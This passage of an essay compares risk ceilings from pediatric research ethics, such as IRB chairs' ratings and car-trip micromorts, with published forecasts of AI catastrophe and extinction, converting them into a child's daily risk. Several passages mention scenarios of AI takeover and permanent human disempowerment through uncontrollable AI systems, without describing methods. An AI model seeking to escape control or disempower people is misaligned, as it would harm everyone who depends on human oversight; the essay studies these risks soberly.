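*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (Shah, Whittle and colleagues, 2004) reports the survey that produced the allergy-test and blood-draw figures. Between May and August 2002, the researchers telephoned the chairs of US boards that reviewed research with children, and 188 of the 224 eligible chairs took part. Most were physicians, and 80 per cent had served on a board for at least six years. The researchers asked them to rate procedures done purely for research, in most cases on healthy 11-year-olds. The table gives the percentage who chose each rating and leaves out those who did not know.

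| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81 | 17 | 1 |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48 | 35 | 9 |
| Confidential survey about sexual activity | 44 | 29 | 19 |
| Allergy skin test | 23 | 43 | 27 |
| Weekly blood draw for six months | 15 | 51 | 32 |
| One dose of an antibiotic with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7 | 30 | 59 |
| Lumbar puncture without sedation, healthy children | 2 | 16 | 78 |
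| Lumbar puncture without sedation, ill children who have had many | 6 | 32 | 56 |

The blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs rated as minimal risk. They split three ways on the allergy test. If the boards followed their chairs' ratings, about two-thirds could approve the test in a study with no benefit to the child, and about a quarter would have to refuse.

Shah and colleagues regarded the allergy test as routine, so they thought many chairs were wrong about it. That is debatable, since Wendler himself later counted the heel prick at birth as the only invasive routine examination. The comparison by Rid and colleagues is better evidence that the chairs were too cautious.

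They also criticised the chairs for rejecting the antibiotic study, which they considered no more dangerous than a rush-hour car trip across town. They put a child's risk of death on such a trip at about 1 in 100,000. By the car-trip figures that Wendler and other colleagues published a year later, the antibiotic is about 17 times as dangerous as a riskier trip at the age of 11 and about 170 times as dangerous as an average one, so the 7 per cent who called it minimal risk were mistaken. Nobody can check whether the risk also exceeds a minor increase, because the rules do not define that term.

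Asking boards to follow the federal definition more closely might not make their risk ratings more consistent. Sixty-two per cent of the chairs reported relying on it a great deal. Their odds of giving the blood draw a higher risk rating were about 2.7 times those of chairs who hardly used it, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.2 to 6). They were also stricter about the survey on sexual activity. Chairs who compared a study with daily life may have had no accident data and pictured a safer life than children actually have. The 2005 figures were not yet available to them.

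The two rows on lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord through a needle, show that slightly more chairs called the procedure minimal risk for children who had already had many. This suggests that a few chairs measured minimal risk by the sick child's own experience. The larger gap in the next column is expected, because boards have to consider an ill child's experience when they judge a minor increase.

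Boards can also change the result by counting more things as benefits, because the limit applies only to net risk. Federal guidance excludes payment, and most commentators would also exclude services the research does not need. Yet 60 per cent of the chairs counted added psychological counselling as a direct benefit to the child, about half counted additional medical care, and 10 per cent counted payment.

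The chairs answered alone, without the specialists whom a board can consult, so their boards might have decided differently.

### Risks above the daily-life level

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, whose recommendations are the basis for the US rules, considered research above minimal risk the hardest question it faced in four years of work. According to *Do U.S. Regulations Allow More than Minor Increase over Minimal Risk*, several members wanted to limit research without direct benefit to the risks of daily life and routine examinations. The Commission decided to permit a minor increase over those risks in some cases, with two members dissenting.

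That paper recommends capping risk at a minor increase over minimal risk in all research without benefit to the child, including studies that go to the Secretary of HHS. The rules set no explicit limit for those studies. The paper's author found no documented case of harm from the missing limit but did not want to wait for one. A further risk level above a minor increase would need a justification, which nobody has supplied, and boards already struggle to interpret the existing levels.

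The paper allows exceptions to its limit, including one for teenagers who understand the research and agree to take part, on the ground that children need special protection mainly because they cannot understand what they are agreeing to. It is unclear how often this exception would apply. Borfitz (2022), in *Assent Process For Pediatric Trials An ‘Experiment For All Of Us’*, reports that there is still no consensus on the age below which children are too young to understand.

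The other exception is for studies whose indirect benefits to the child justify the risk. An expert panel reviewed a study that gave healthy children a drug before they donated bone marrow to a sick sibling. The drug raised the number of stem cells doctors could collect. The panel found that the risk to the donors was more than a minor increase over minimal risk, and one member considered it excessive. The panel still recommended approval, because a donor could benefit psychologically from helping a sibling. This reasoning is hard to extend to strangers, to whom a child has no such attachment.

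DeGrazia, Groman and Lee (2017), in *Defining the Boundaries of a Right to Adequate Protection*, start from the child's moral right to adequate protection and propose "relatively minor" risk as the limit for research without direct benefit. If the limit comes from a right, a larger benefit to other people presumably cannot raise it very far. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total benefits and harms, could accept a much greater risk to one child if enough future patients gained from it. On that view, there is no fixed limit, and the comparison with car trips has no special importance.

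### What the public would accept

Will Schupmann, Wendler and a colleague ran the public survey online between 23 June and 14 July 2020, and the American Academy of Pediatrics published it in its journal. According to HealthDay's *U.S. adults support net-risk pediatric research* (2021), they randomly assigned each person to one of four scenarios, with procedures of increasing risk. Each person then considered their assigned procedure in three studies, each more valuable to society than the last.

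About 91 per cent approved of a blood draw for research and 69 per cent approved of a bone marrow biopsy, in which a doctor removes marrow with a needle. Approval rose with the value of the study, and it rose significantly more for the riskier procedures. However, 15.5 per cent thought it was never appropriate to expose children to research risks for other people's benefit.

The survey's most permissive result concerned studies with a 1 per cent chance of death for children with a short life expectancy. About half of respondents supported such studies, and a quarter would have let their own child join one. If this was one of the four scenarios, only about 415 of the 1,658 respondents answered it, so sampling error alone could move the result by about five percentage points in either direction.

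Wendler told Relias Media that boards may be turning down riskier studies because they wrongly believe that the public opposes them. The survey supports a modest version of this claim, since most people accept a marrow biopsy, which many boards would not allow as minimal risk. But Wendler's argument about daily risks makes it difficult to use the 1 per cent result as a moral limit. If people judge everyday risks so poorly that accepting them justifies nothing, their answers about an unfamiliar, hypothetical risk deserve no more trust. Even when told the probability, respondents can still assume that someone else's child will die.

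Parents who face such decisions seem to be more cautious. *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* describes interviews with 17 parents of children with this fatal muscle disease. Seven found a 1 per cent risk of death very worrying or unacceptable, even though the therapy might help their own child. Parents who were concerned about that risk considered 1 in 100,000 more acceptable.

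Parents may also object to a procedure for reasons unrelated to the risk of death. In *Caregiver decision-making on pediatric research participation in congenital heart disease*, a study in western China, caregivers generally accepted extra samples taken during a child's routine blood test but often resisted a separate needle stick only for research. Both studies interviewed families of seriously ill children, so neither can show how parents of healthy children would decide.

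### Which ceilings are defensible

A ceiling of zero is a consistent position, and the theologian Paul Ramsey defended something close to it. He thought parents should not enrol young children in research that offered them no benefit, and he accepted that much valuable research might never happen as a result. People who think that loss is too great have to choose a ceiling above zero.

For a healthy child who gains nothing from the research, the best-supported limit is about the risk of one ordinary car trip. Binik's defence fits this limit, since parents do take children on drives that don't benefit them, and Wendler's charity comparison probably gives a similar result. The limit allows 0.06 to 0.6 micromorts for children aged 14 and under and 0.4 to 4 for older teenagers.

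A ceiling of about 10 micromorts, the published risk of an anaesthetic, can be defended only as a minor increase over minimal risk. Most of the chairs thought it too high even for that category, and the rules do not allow a minor increase for every child, so it would be a generous general ceiling.

The defensible ceilings run from 0.06 to about 10 micromorts, a roughly 170-fold range, excluding zero and the survey's 1 per cent, which concerned only children expected to die young. Much of that range reflects the child's age and the choice of trip, and the rest comes from disagreement over whether to allow more risk than daily life contains. Each figure covers a single trip or procedure, and none of the arguments for them establishes how many such risks a guardian may accept for a child over a year or a childhood.

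## What the published AI estimates say, and about which outcome

Every limit from research ethics applies to the risk to one child, and the figures for that risk give the child's chance of dying. Published estimates of AI catastrophe cover several outcomes, from a disaster that kills fifty people to human extinction. They cover periods from three years to all of the future, and some apply only if AI advances rapidly or if nobody regulates it. Different people have given 10 per cent as the chance of extinction within a decade, the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power at any time, and the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 if progress is rapid.

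All of these figures are judgements, since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count.

### The death of a tenth of humanity

The most detailed recent forecasts of mass death come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about AI. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

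The Institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. The five-year limit applies to the deaths, while the forecasts cover longer periods ending in 2030, 2050 or 2100. Human extinction would count if it happened within five years, but a permanent loss of human control that killed few people would not.

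In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the medians rise to 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The Institute published the medians without the spread around them, so readers cannot tell how many experts gave answers close to zero.

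Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The panel also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the expert median by 2100 was 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for AI. The Institute calculated the share of the total that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was 67 per cent in the rapid scenario and about 30 per cent in the slow one. In the slow scenario, the 2 per cent estimate for AI implies a total of about 7 per cent, although medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. On these figures, the risk from all other causes is about 5 per cent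 in both scenarios, and AI accounts for nearly all of the difference between their totals.

This split depends on what people count as AI-related. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. If AI systems helped to start a war, an expert in the first group might count it as AI-related, while one in the second might not.

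A guardian would want an unconditional figure, which requires a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the same panel, reports experts' predictions of how the panel would vote on which scenario came closest to what had happened by 2030. On average, the experts expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28 per cent to choose slow progress. The Institute first reported the 23 per cent as an ordinary probability and reworded it after a critic objected. An expected share of votes can differ widely from a probability. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would give almost the same answer as someone who thought rapid progress had a one in four chance.

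Treating the shares as probabilities still gives a rough figure. The rapid scenario contributes 23 per cent of 10 per cent and the slow one 28 per cent of 2 per cent, or about 2.9 per cent together by 2100. If the risk in the remaining 49 per cent of cases lies between the slow and rapid figures, they add between 1 and 4.9 points, for a total of about 4 to 8 per cent.

An earlier project by the same researchers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, used a similar definition without a condition on AI progress. Its participants forecast the risks and then tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 per cent. That gap is about as wide as the one between the 2026 experts' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios.

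### Disasters with a lower threshold

The 2026 panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

Experts and superforecasters also estimated that if such an event happens at all, there is a 50 per cent chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25 per cent chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the expert medians for whether and when it happens gives an overall chance of about 31 per cent by 2035 and 16 per cent by 2031. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less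 often.

The 62 per cent figure is a poor measure of the risk to any particular child, because fifty deaths among eight billion people would hardly change anyone's chance of dying. A cyberattack that shut down banks and cost $100 billion could also qualify without killing anybody.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert study from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, also counts large financial losses as catastrophic, so its estimates don't measure the risk of death alone. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds of a Delphi study, in which they could revise their answers after seeing the group's. If business continued as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance each of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion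 in financial losses.

With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Inequality and unemployment could cost $100 billion without causing a million deaths, so a figure above 10 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. Adding up the estimates for all 18 risks would not give a total, because the risks overlap. For example, a cyberattack using a dangerous new capability could fall under two of them.

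These results don't necessarily conflict with the forecasting panel's estimate of 1 per cent by 2030 for rapid progress, because the panel's threshold for deaths is about 800 times as high. The panel's smaller disaster is a closer comparison, because both questions include $100 billion in losses. The panel's answers imply about a 16 per cent chance of at least one such event by 2031, while the Delphi experts gave more than 10 per cent to each of 18 risks a year earlier. The Delphi experts therefore seem more pessimistic, unless most of them had the same few disasters in mind or counted losses that build up gradually.

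### Extinction or permanent loss of human power

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. AI Impacts published the latest round, from December 2024, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the main question on catastrophe, respondents estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means that people survive but lose the ability to decide their own future. The question sets no time limit.

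Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because some people gave very large answers. Across the question's three versions, which 1,489 people answered, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent at least 25 per cent.

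The tenth of invited researchers who responded may be more or less worried than those who did not. AI Impacts also thinks the survey has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

The median had doubled from 5 per cent in the 2023 round, but the mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift among those near the middle can move the median from 5 to 10. Concern has probably increased, but by less than the median did.

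The survey's other results give some idea of when the researchers expect the danger to arrive. Their median date for a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, when a child born in 2024 will turn eighteen. In the 2016 round, the date was 2061. But when the later survey asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain why the answers are 56 years apart.

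A 10 per cent estimate did not always go with a wish to slow AI down. Thirty-four per cent of the researchers would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29 per cent preferred the current pace, and 34 per cent preferred a slower one. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a different survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

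Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer. People can think a 10 per cent chance of disaster is realistic and still spend more time worrying about false information, which 83 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern.

### How the wording changes the answer

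Earlier rounds of the survey help to explain why published figures for "extinction risk" differ. In both 2016 (352 respondents) and 2022 (738 respondents), the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", a description that could include outcomes that kill nobody. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that another team found 2 per cent with a similar question.

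*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods discusses four versions of the question that year. Three had a median of 5 per cent. The fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment that happens because people cannot control AI systems, had a median of 10 per cent. That is only one way AI could cause those outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the different versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the wording of the question doubled the median.

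One of the 2023 versions of the question covered a period of 100 years, and the mean answer was 14.4 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, calls this an "extinction risk", although the question also included disempowerment, so a reader could easily take the full 14.4 per cent as the chance that everyone dies.

Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones.

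People who work on preventing such disasters give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25 per cent and their mean 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. People who thought the risk was tiny would seldom have chosen this work, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

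The summit question did not mention AI. One respondent thought extinction itself would be fairly hard to bring about, and that most of the risk came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Since nobody's estimate for AI alone can exceed their estimate for all causes, the group's median for AI could have been at most 25 per cent.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count the loss of human control as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. These are very different outcomes to compare with a child's risk of death.

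Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI systems took over, about half of the people alive would die, averaged over the possible outcomes, and that the chance of literal extinction would be around 25 per cent. If he is roughly right, the chance that a person alive at the time would die because of an AI takeover is about half the chance of the takeover itself.

The condition in a question can affect the answers as much as the outcome it asks about. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the AI Impacts wording but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk based on a book that Soares co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer rose from between 40 and 60 per cent to between 60 and 80 per cent after a quarter-hour speech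 and a discussion. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer afterwards, and two gave a lower one. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are likely to be worried already, and Kestin and Soares accept that the added assumption may also have raised the answers.

Researchers have also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The researchers warn that these are not independent judgements. Language models learn from human writing, which probably includes reports of the earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence for the figure.

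### Extinction alone

Fewer forecasts cover extinction alone. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Each group's figure for extinction is a quarter or less of its figure for the death of a tenth of humanity, so most of the risk they forecast was of disasters that some people would survive.

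Individuals made several well-known estimates in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI systems in line with human values, supported Coxon's concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger saying that the people building AI "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and reports his estimate of a greater than 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade.

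The article's summary wrongly gives the window as "this decade", which would end after about four years instead of ten. The condition attached to the figure is also uncertain. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and that his figure applied without proper safeguards. If so, the figure is conditional, and his unconditional estimate might be lower. Most people who repeat the figure leave the condition out.

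Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to develop the methods behind modern AI, was more tentative that month. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he told the BBC a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Judging someone else's figure reasonable is weaker than offering one of his own, and his answer would also be compatible with an estimate of 5 or 20 per cent.

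The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a time frame. According to a news report it cites, Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

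The Nanda and Irving estimates appeared in interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies and published 12. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative. It found the interviewees through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and safety researchers were over-represented. The interviews show that some current and former employees hold these views, but not how common the views are.

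*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists older personal estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at 99.9 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book with Soares, is above 95 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is at 10 to 25 per cent, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent, and Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent. The list gives no dates, and it mixes estimates of extinction with estimates of any permanent catastrophe, so the figures differ partly because the definitions do.

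### The lowest estimates

Low estimates matter most for the comparison with research ethics. If only the high estimates exceeded the risk a guardian may accept for a child, anyone who doubted those estimates could dismiss the problem.

The lowest estimate in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, at under 0.01 per cent, or less than one in 10,000. It has no stated time window or outcome, so it is hard to use as more than a rough upper limit on his view.

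The 2022 tournament gives lower figures and specifies the outcome and time window. Among the superforecasters and experts who gave an answer above zero, the 5th percentile for AI extinction by 2100 was about 0.00009 per cent, or just under one in a million. The 95th percentile was 37 per cent, about 400,000 times as high. Seven more participants put the risk at exactly zero, which is a much stronger claim than one in a million because it means no evidence could ever make AI extinction worth considering.

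Of those who gave a figure above zero, 95 per cent put the risk at or above the 5th percentile. The median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent is a better choice for a low estimate that many careful people share. Superforecasters had done well on other questions, and about half of them thought the risk was higher. But the tournament took place in 2022, before the later rounds of the AI Impacts survey, and superforecasters may have changed their minds since.

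The 2026 panel's estimate of 0.08 per cent is lower still, but for different reasons. It covers only the period to 2030 and assumes slow progress. The same experts, who expect the danger to grow, gave 2 per cent for the slow scenario by 2100, so the lower figure cannot be used as a sceptic's estimate for the whole century.

### The estimates side by side

The table groups the estimates by outcome, starting with extinction. Values are medians unless marked otherwise. A dash under "Condition" means the forecaster stated no condition.

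| Outcome | Window | Condition | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | To 2100 | — | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3%; 5th to 95th percentile 0.00009% to 37%, excluding zeros | 2022 tournament |
| Extinction | Ten years from September 2026 | Possibly without proper safeguards | Over 10% (Hubinger) | Los Angeles Times, Maxwell |
| Extinction | Ten years from September 2026 | — | 10% "not unreasonable" (Hinton) | International Business Times |
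| Extinction | None given | — | At least 10% (Nanda) | The Jerusalem Post |
| Extinction | None given | — | About 50% (Irving) | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Extinction | Three years from September 2026 | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% (Williams, as reported) | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Extinction or other permanent catastrophe | None given | — | Under 0.01% (LeCun) | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
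| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | — | 10%, mean 18.3% (December 2024) | Portfolio |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | — | 5%, mean 16.2% (2023) | Kestin and Soares |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | — | Mean 14.4% (2023) | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | To 2100 | — | 25%; middle half 14% to 50% | Summit survey, February 2026 |
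| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | AI companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% before a talk, 60–80% after | Kestin and Soares |
| Over 10% of people dead within five years | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%, 1% and 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 10% of people dead within five years | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1%, 5% and 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
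| Over 10% of people dead within five years | To 2100 | — | Superforecasters about 2%, AI experts 12% | 2022 tournament |
| Catastrophe such as over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025 to 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Catastrophe such as over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025 to 2030 | Practical safeguards | Over 10% for each of 5 risks out of 24 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
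| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | — | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |

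## Converting both figures to one child's risk over one period

Anyone who compares a catastrophe estimate with a ceiling from research ethics first has to convert both to one child's risk over one period.

Journalists ran into this problem in 2016. Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, reported that people are more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. He gave an American's chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*, complained that the study behind the claim was full of "egregious probability blunders". Comparing a lifetime chance of extinction with the yearly crash figure instead of the lifetime one makes extinction look 78 times more likely relative to a crash.

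### From an event to a child's daily risk

The conversion has two steps. The results below are original arithmetic on published figures, and none of the forecasters has endorsed them.

1. Multiply the probability of the event by the share of people it would kill. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would kill half of humanity, each person's risk is 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 micromorts.
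2. Spread the probability over its window. If the event has probability *P* over *T* years and the danger stays constant, its hazard rate is λ = −ln(1 − *P*)/*T* per year. Multiplying λ by the share of people who die, and dividing by 365.25, gives the child's risk per day.

The formula contains a logarithm because the event can happen only once. The chance of getting through all *T* years without it is e^(−λ*T*), which must equal 1 − *P*. When *P* is small, simply dividing *P* by *T* gives almost the same λ. For 10 per cent over 74.5 years, division gives 0.134 per cent a year and the formula gives 0.141. For 70 per cent within three years, division gives 23 per cent a year and the formula gives 40 per cent, so division gives a rate that is far too low for the most pessimistic estimates.

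Two checks suggest that the method works. First, a chance of 1 in 9,395 a year over 78 years comes to about 1 in 120, which matches Geier's lifetime figure. Second, the online analysis *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament into yearly probabilities with the formula 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/78), where 78 is the number of years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. For the 95th percentile forecast of AI extinction, the formula gives 0.593 per cent a year, close to the hazard rate of 0.595 per cent.

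The first step assumes that a child is as likely to die as anyone else. That is true of extinction, in which everyone dies, but a famine would probably kill small children at a higher rate than adults, and a war might kill them at a lower rate.

### The case of 0.08 per cent by 2030

The lowest forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is a 0.08 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow. The panel finished answering in June 2026. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the forecast covers about four and a half years, or 1,644 days.

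The catastrophe could kill between a tenth of people and everyone, so a 0.08 per cent chance of it gives a child a risk of 80 to 800 micromorts over the whole window. Spread over 1,644 days, that is about 0.05 to 0.5 micromorts a day.

Wendler, Belsky and colleagues estimate the risk of an average car trip at 0.06 micromorts for a child of 14 or under, and that of a riskier but ordinary trip at 0.6. The forecast adds a daily risk somewhat below that of one average car trip at the low end, and somewhat below that of one riskier trip at the high end. Many parents would accept that without much thought. Over the whole period, though, the risk equals that of 1,300 to 13,000 average car trips. If a guardian may accept the risk of only one average trip, the total exceeds the limit by three or four orders of magnitude.

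Whether this forecast passes the comparison with a daily car trip also depends on what "by 2030" means. If the Institute meant by the start of that year, the window shrinks to three and a half years and the lower figure rises to 0.063 micromorts a day, just above the risk of an average car trip.

The low figure also holds only if AI progress is slow. If we weight each of the panel's scenarios by the share of votes experts expected it to receive, as a rough substitute for its probability, the overall chance is about 0.3 to 0.7 per cent by 2030. A child's risk would then be 0.2 to 4.5 micromorts a day, equal to the risk of three to 75 average car trips.

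### Higher forecasts, and the tournament's lowest

If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert gives a 1 per cent chance of AI catastrophe by 2030. That is 1,000 to 10,000 micromorts over the period, or 0.6 to 6 a day. Even the low end is equivalent to about one riskier trip every day. The high end is four times a child's present risk of death from all causes, which the review board of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia puts at about 1.5 micromorts a day.

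The same experts put the risk by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progress is rapid. This is ten times the earlier estimate, but it covers a period more than sixteen times as long, so the daily risk is lower, at about 0.4 to 4 micromorts.

The tournament's 5th percentile estimate is far lower than all of these, at just under a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI by 2100. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts this to 1.21 in 100 million a year, or about 0.00003 micromorts a day. A child would take five years to accumulate the risk of one average car trip, and over the full 78 years would accumulate 0.9 micromorts, the equivalent of 16 trips. A person who holds this view can say that the risk of extinction from AI is well within what guardians accept every day.

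Few of the participants held that view. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives a median of 0.0129 per cent a year for superforecasters and experts combined, excluding zeros. That is about 10,000 times the 5th percentile, and equivalent to the risk of six average car trips a day. Six of the seven participants who answered exactly zero were superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, found that four months of discussion between people who disagreed, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the low or the high estimates.

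The table gives the results for eight forecasts. Where a result is a range, the low end assumes a disaster that kills a tenth of people and the high end assumes one that kills everyone. The daily figures assume the danger is the same every day.

| Forecast | Window | Micromorts over the window | Micromorts a day | Average car trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, slow progress: 0.08% | 4.5 years | 80 to 800 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 8 |
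| Panel, rapid progress: 1% | 4.5 years | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.6 to 6 | 10 to 100 |
| Panel, slow progress: 2% | 74.5 years | 2,000 to 20,000 | 0.07 to 0.7 | 1.2 to 12 |
| Panel, rapid progress: 10% | 74.5 years | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.4 to 4 | 6 to 65 |
| Tournament, 5th percentile, extinction: 0.00009% | 78 years | 0.9 | 0.00003 | One every five years |
| Tournament, median superforecaster, extinction: 0.38% | 78 years | 3,800 | 0.13 | 2 |
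| Tournament, median AI expert, extinction: 3% | 78 years | 30,000 | 1.1 | 18 |
| Hubinger, extinction: over 10% | 10 years | Over 100,000 | Over 29 | Over 480 |

Hubinger's estimate works out to 29 micromorts a day for ten years, the same risk of death as having nearly three general anaesthetics every day over that period.

### Events that are likely but add almost nothing

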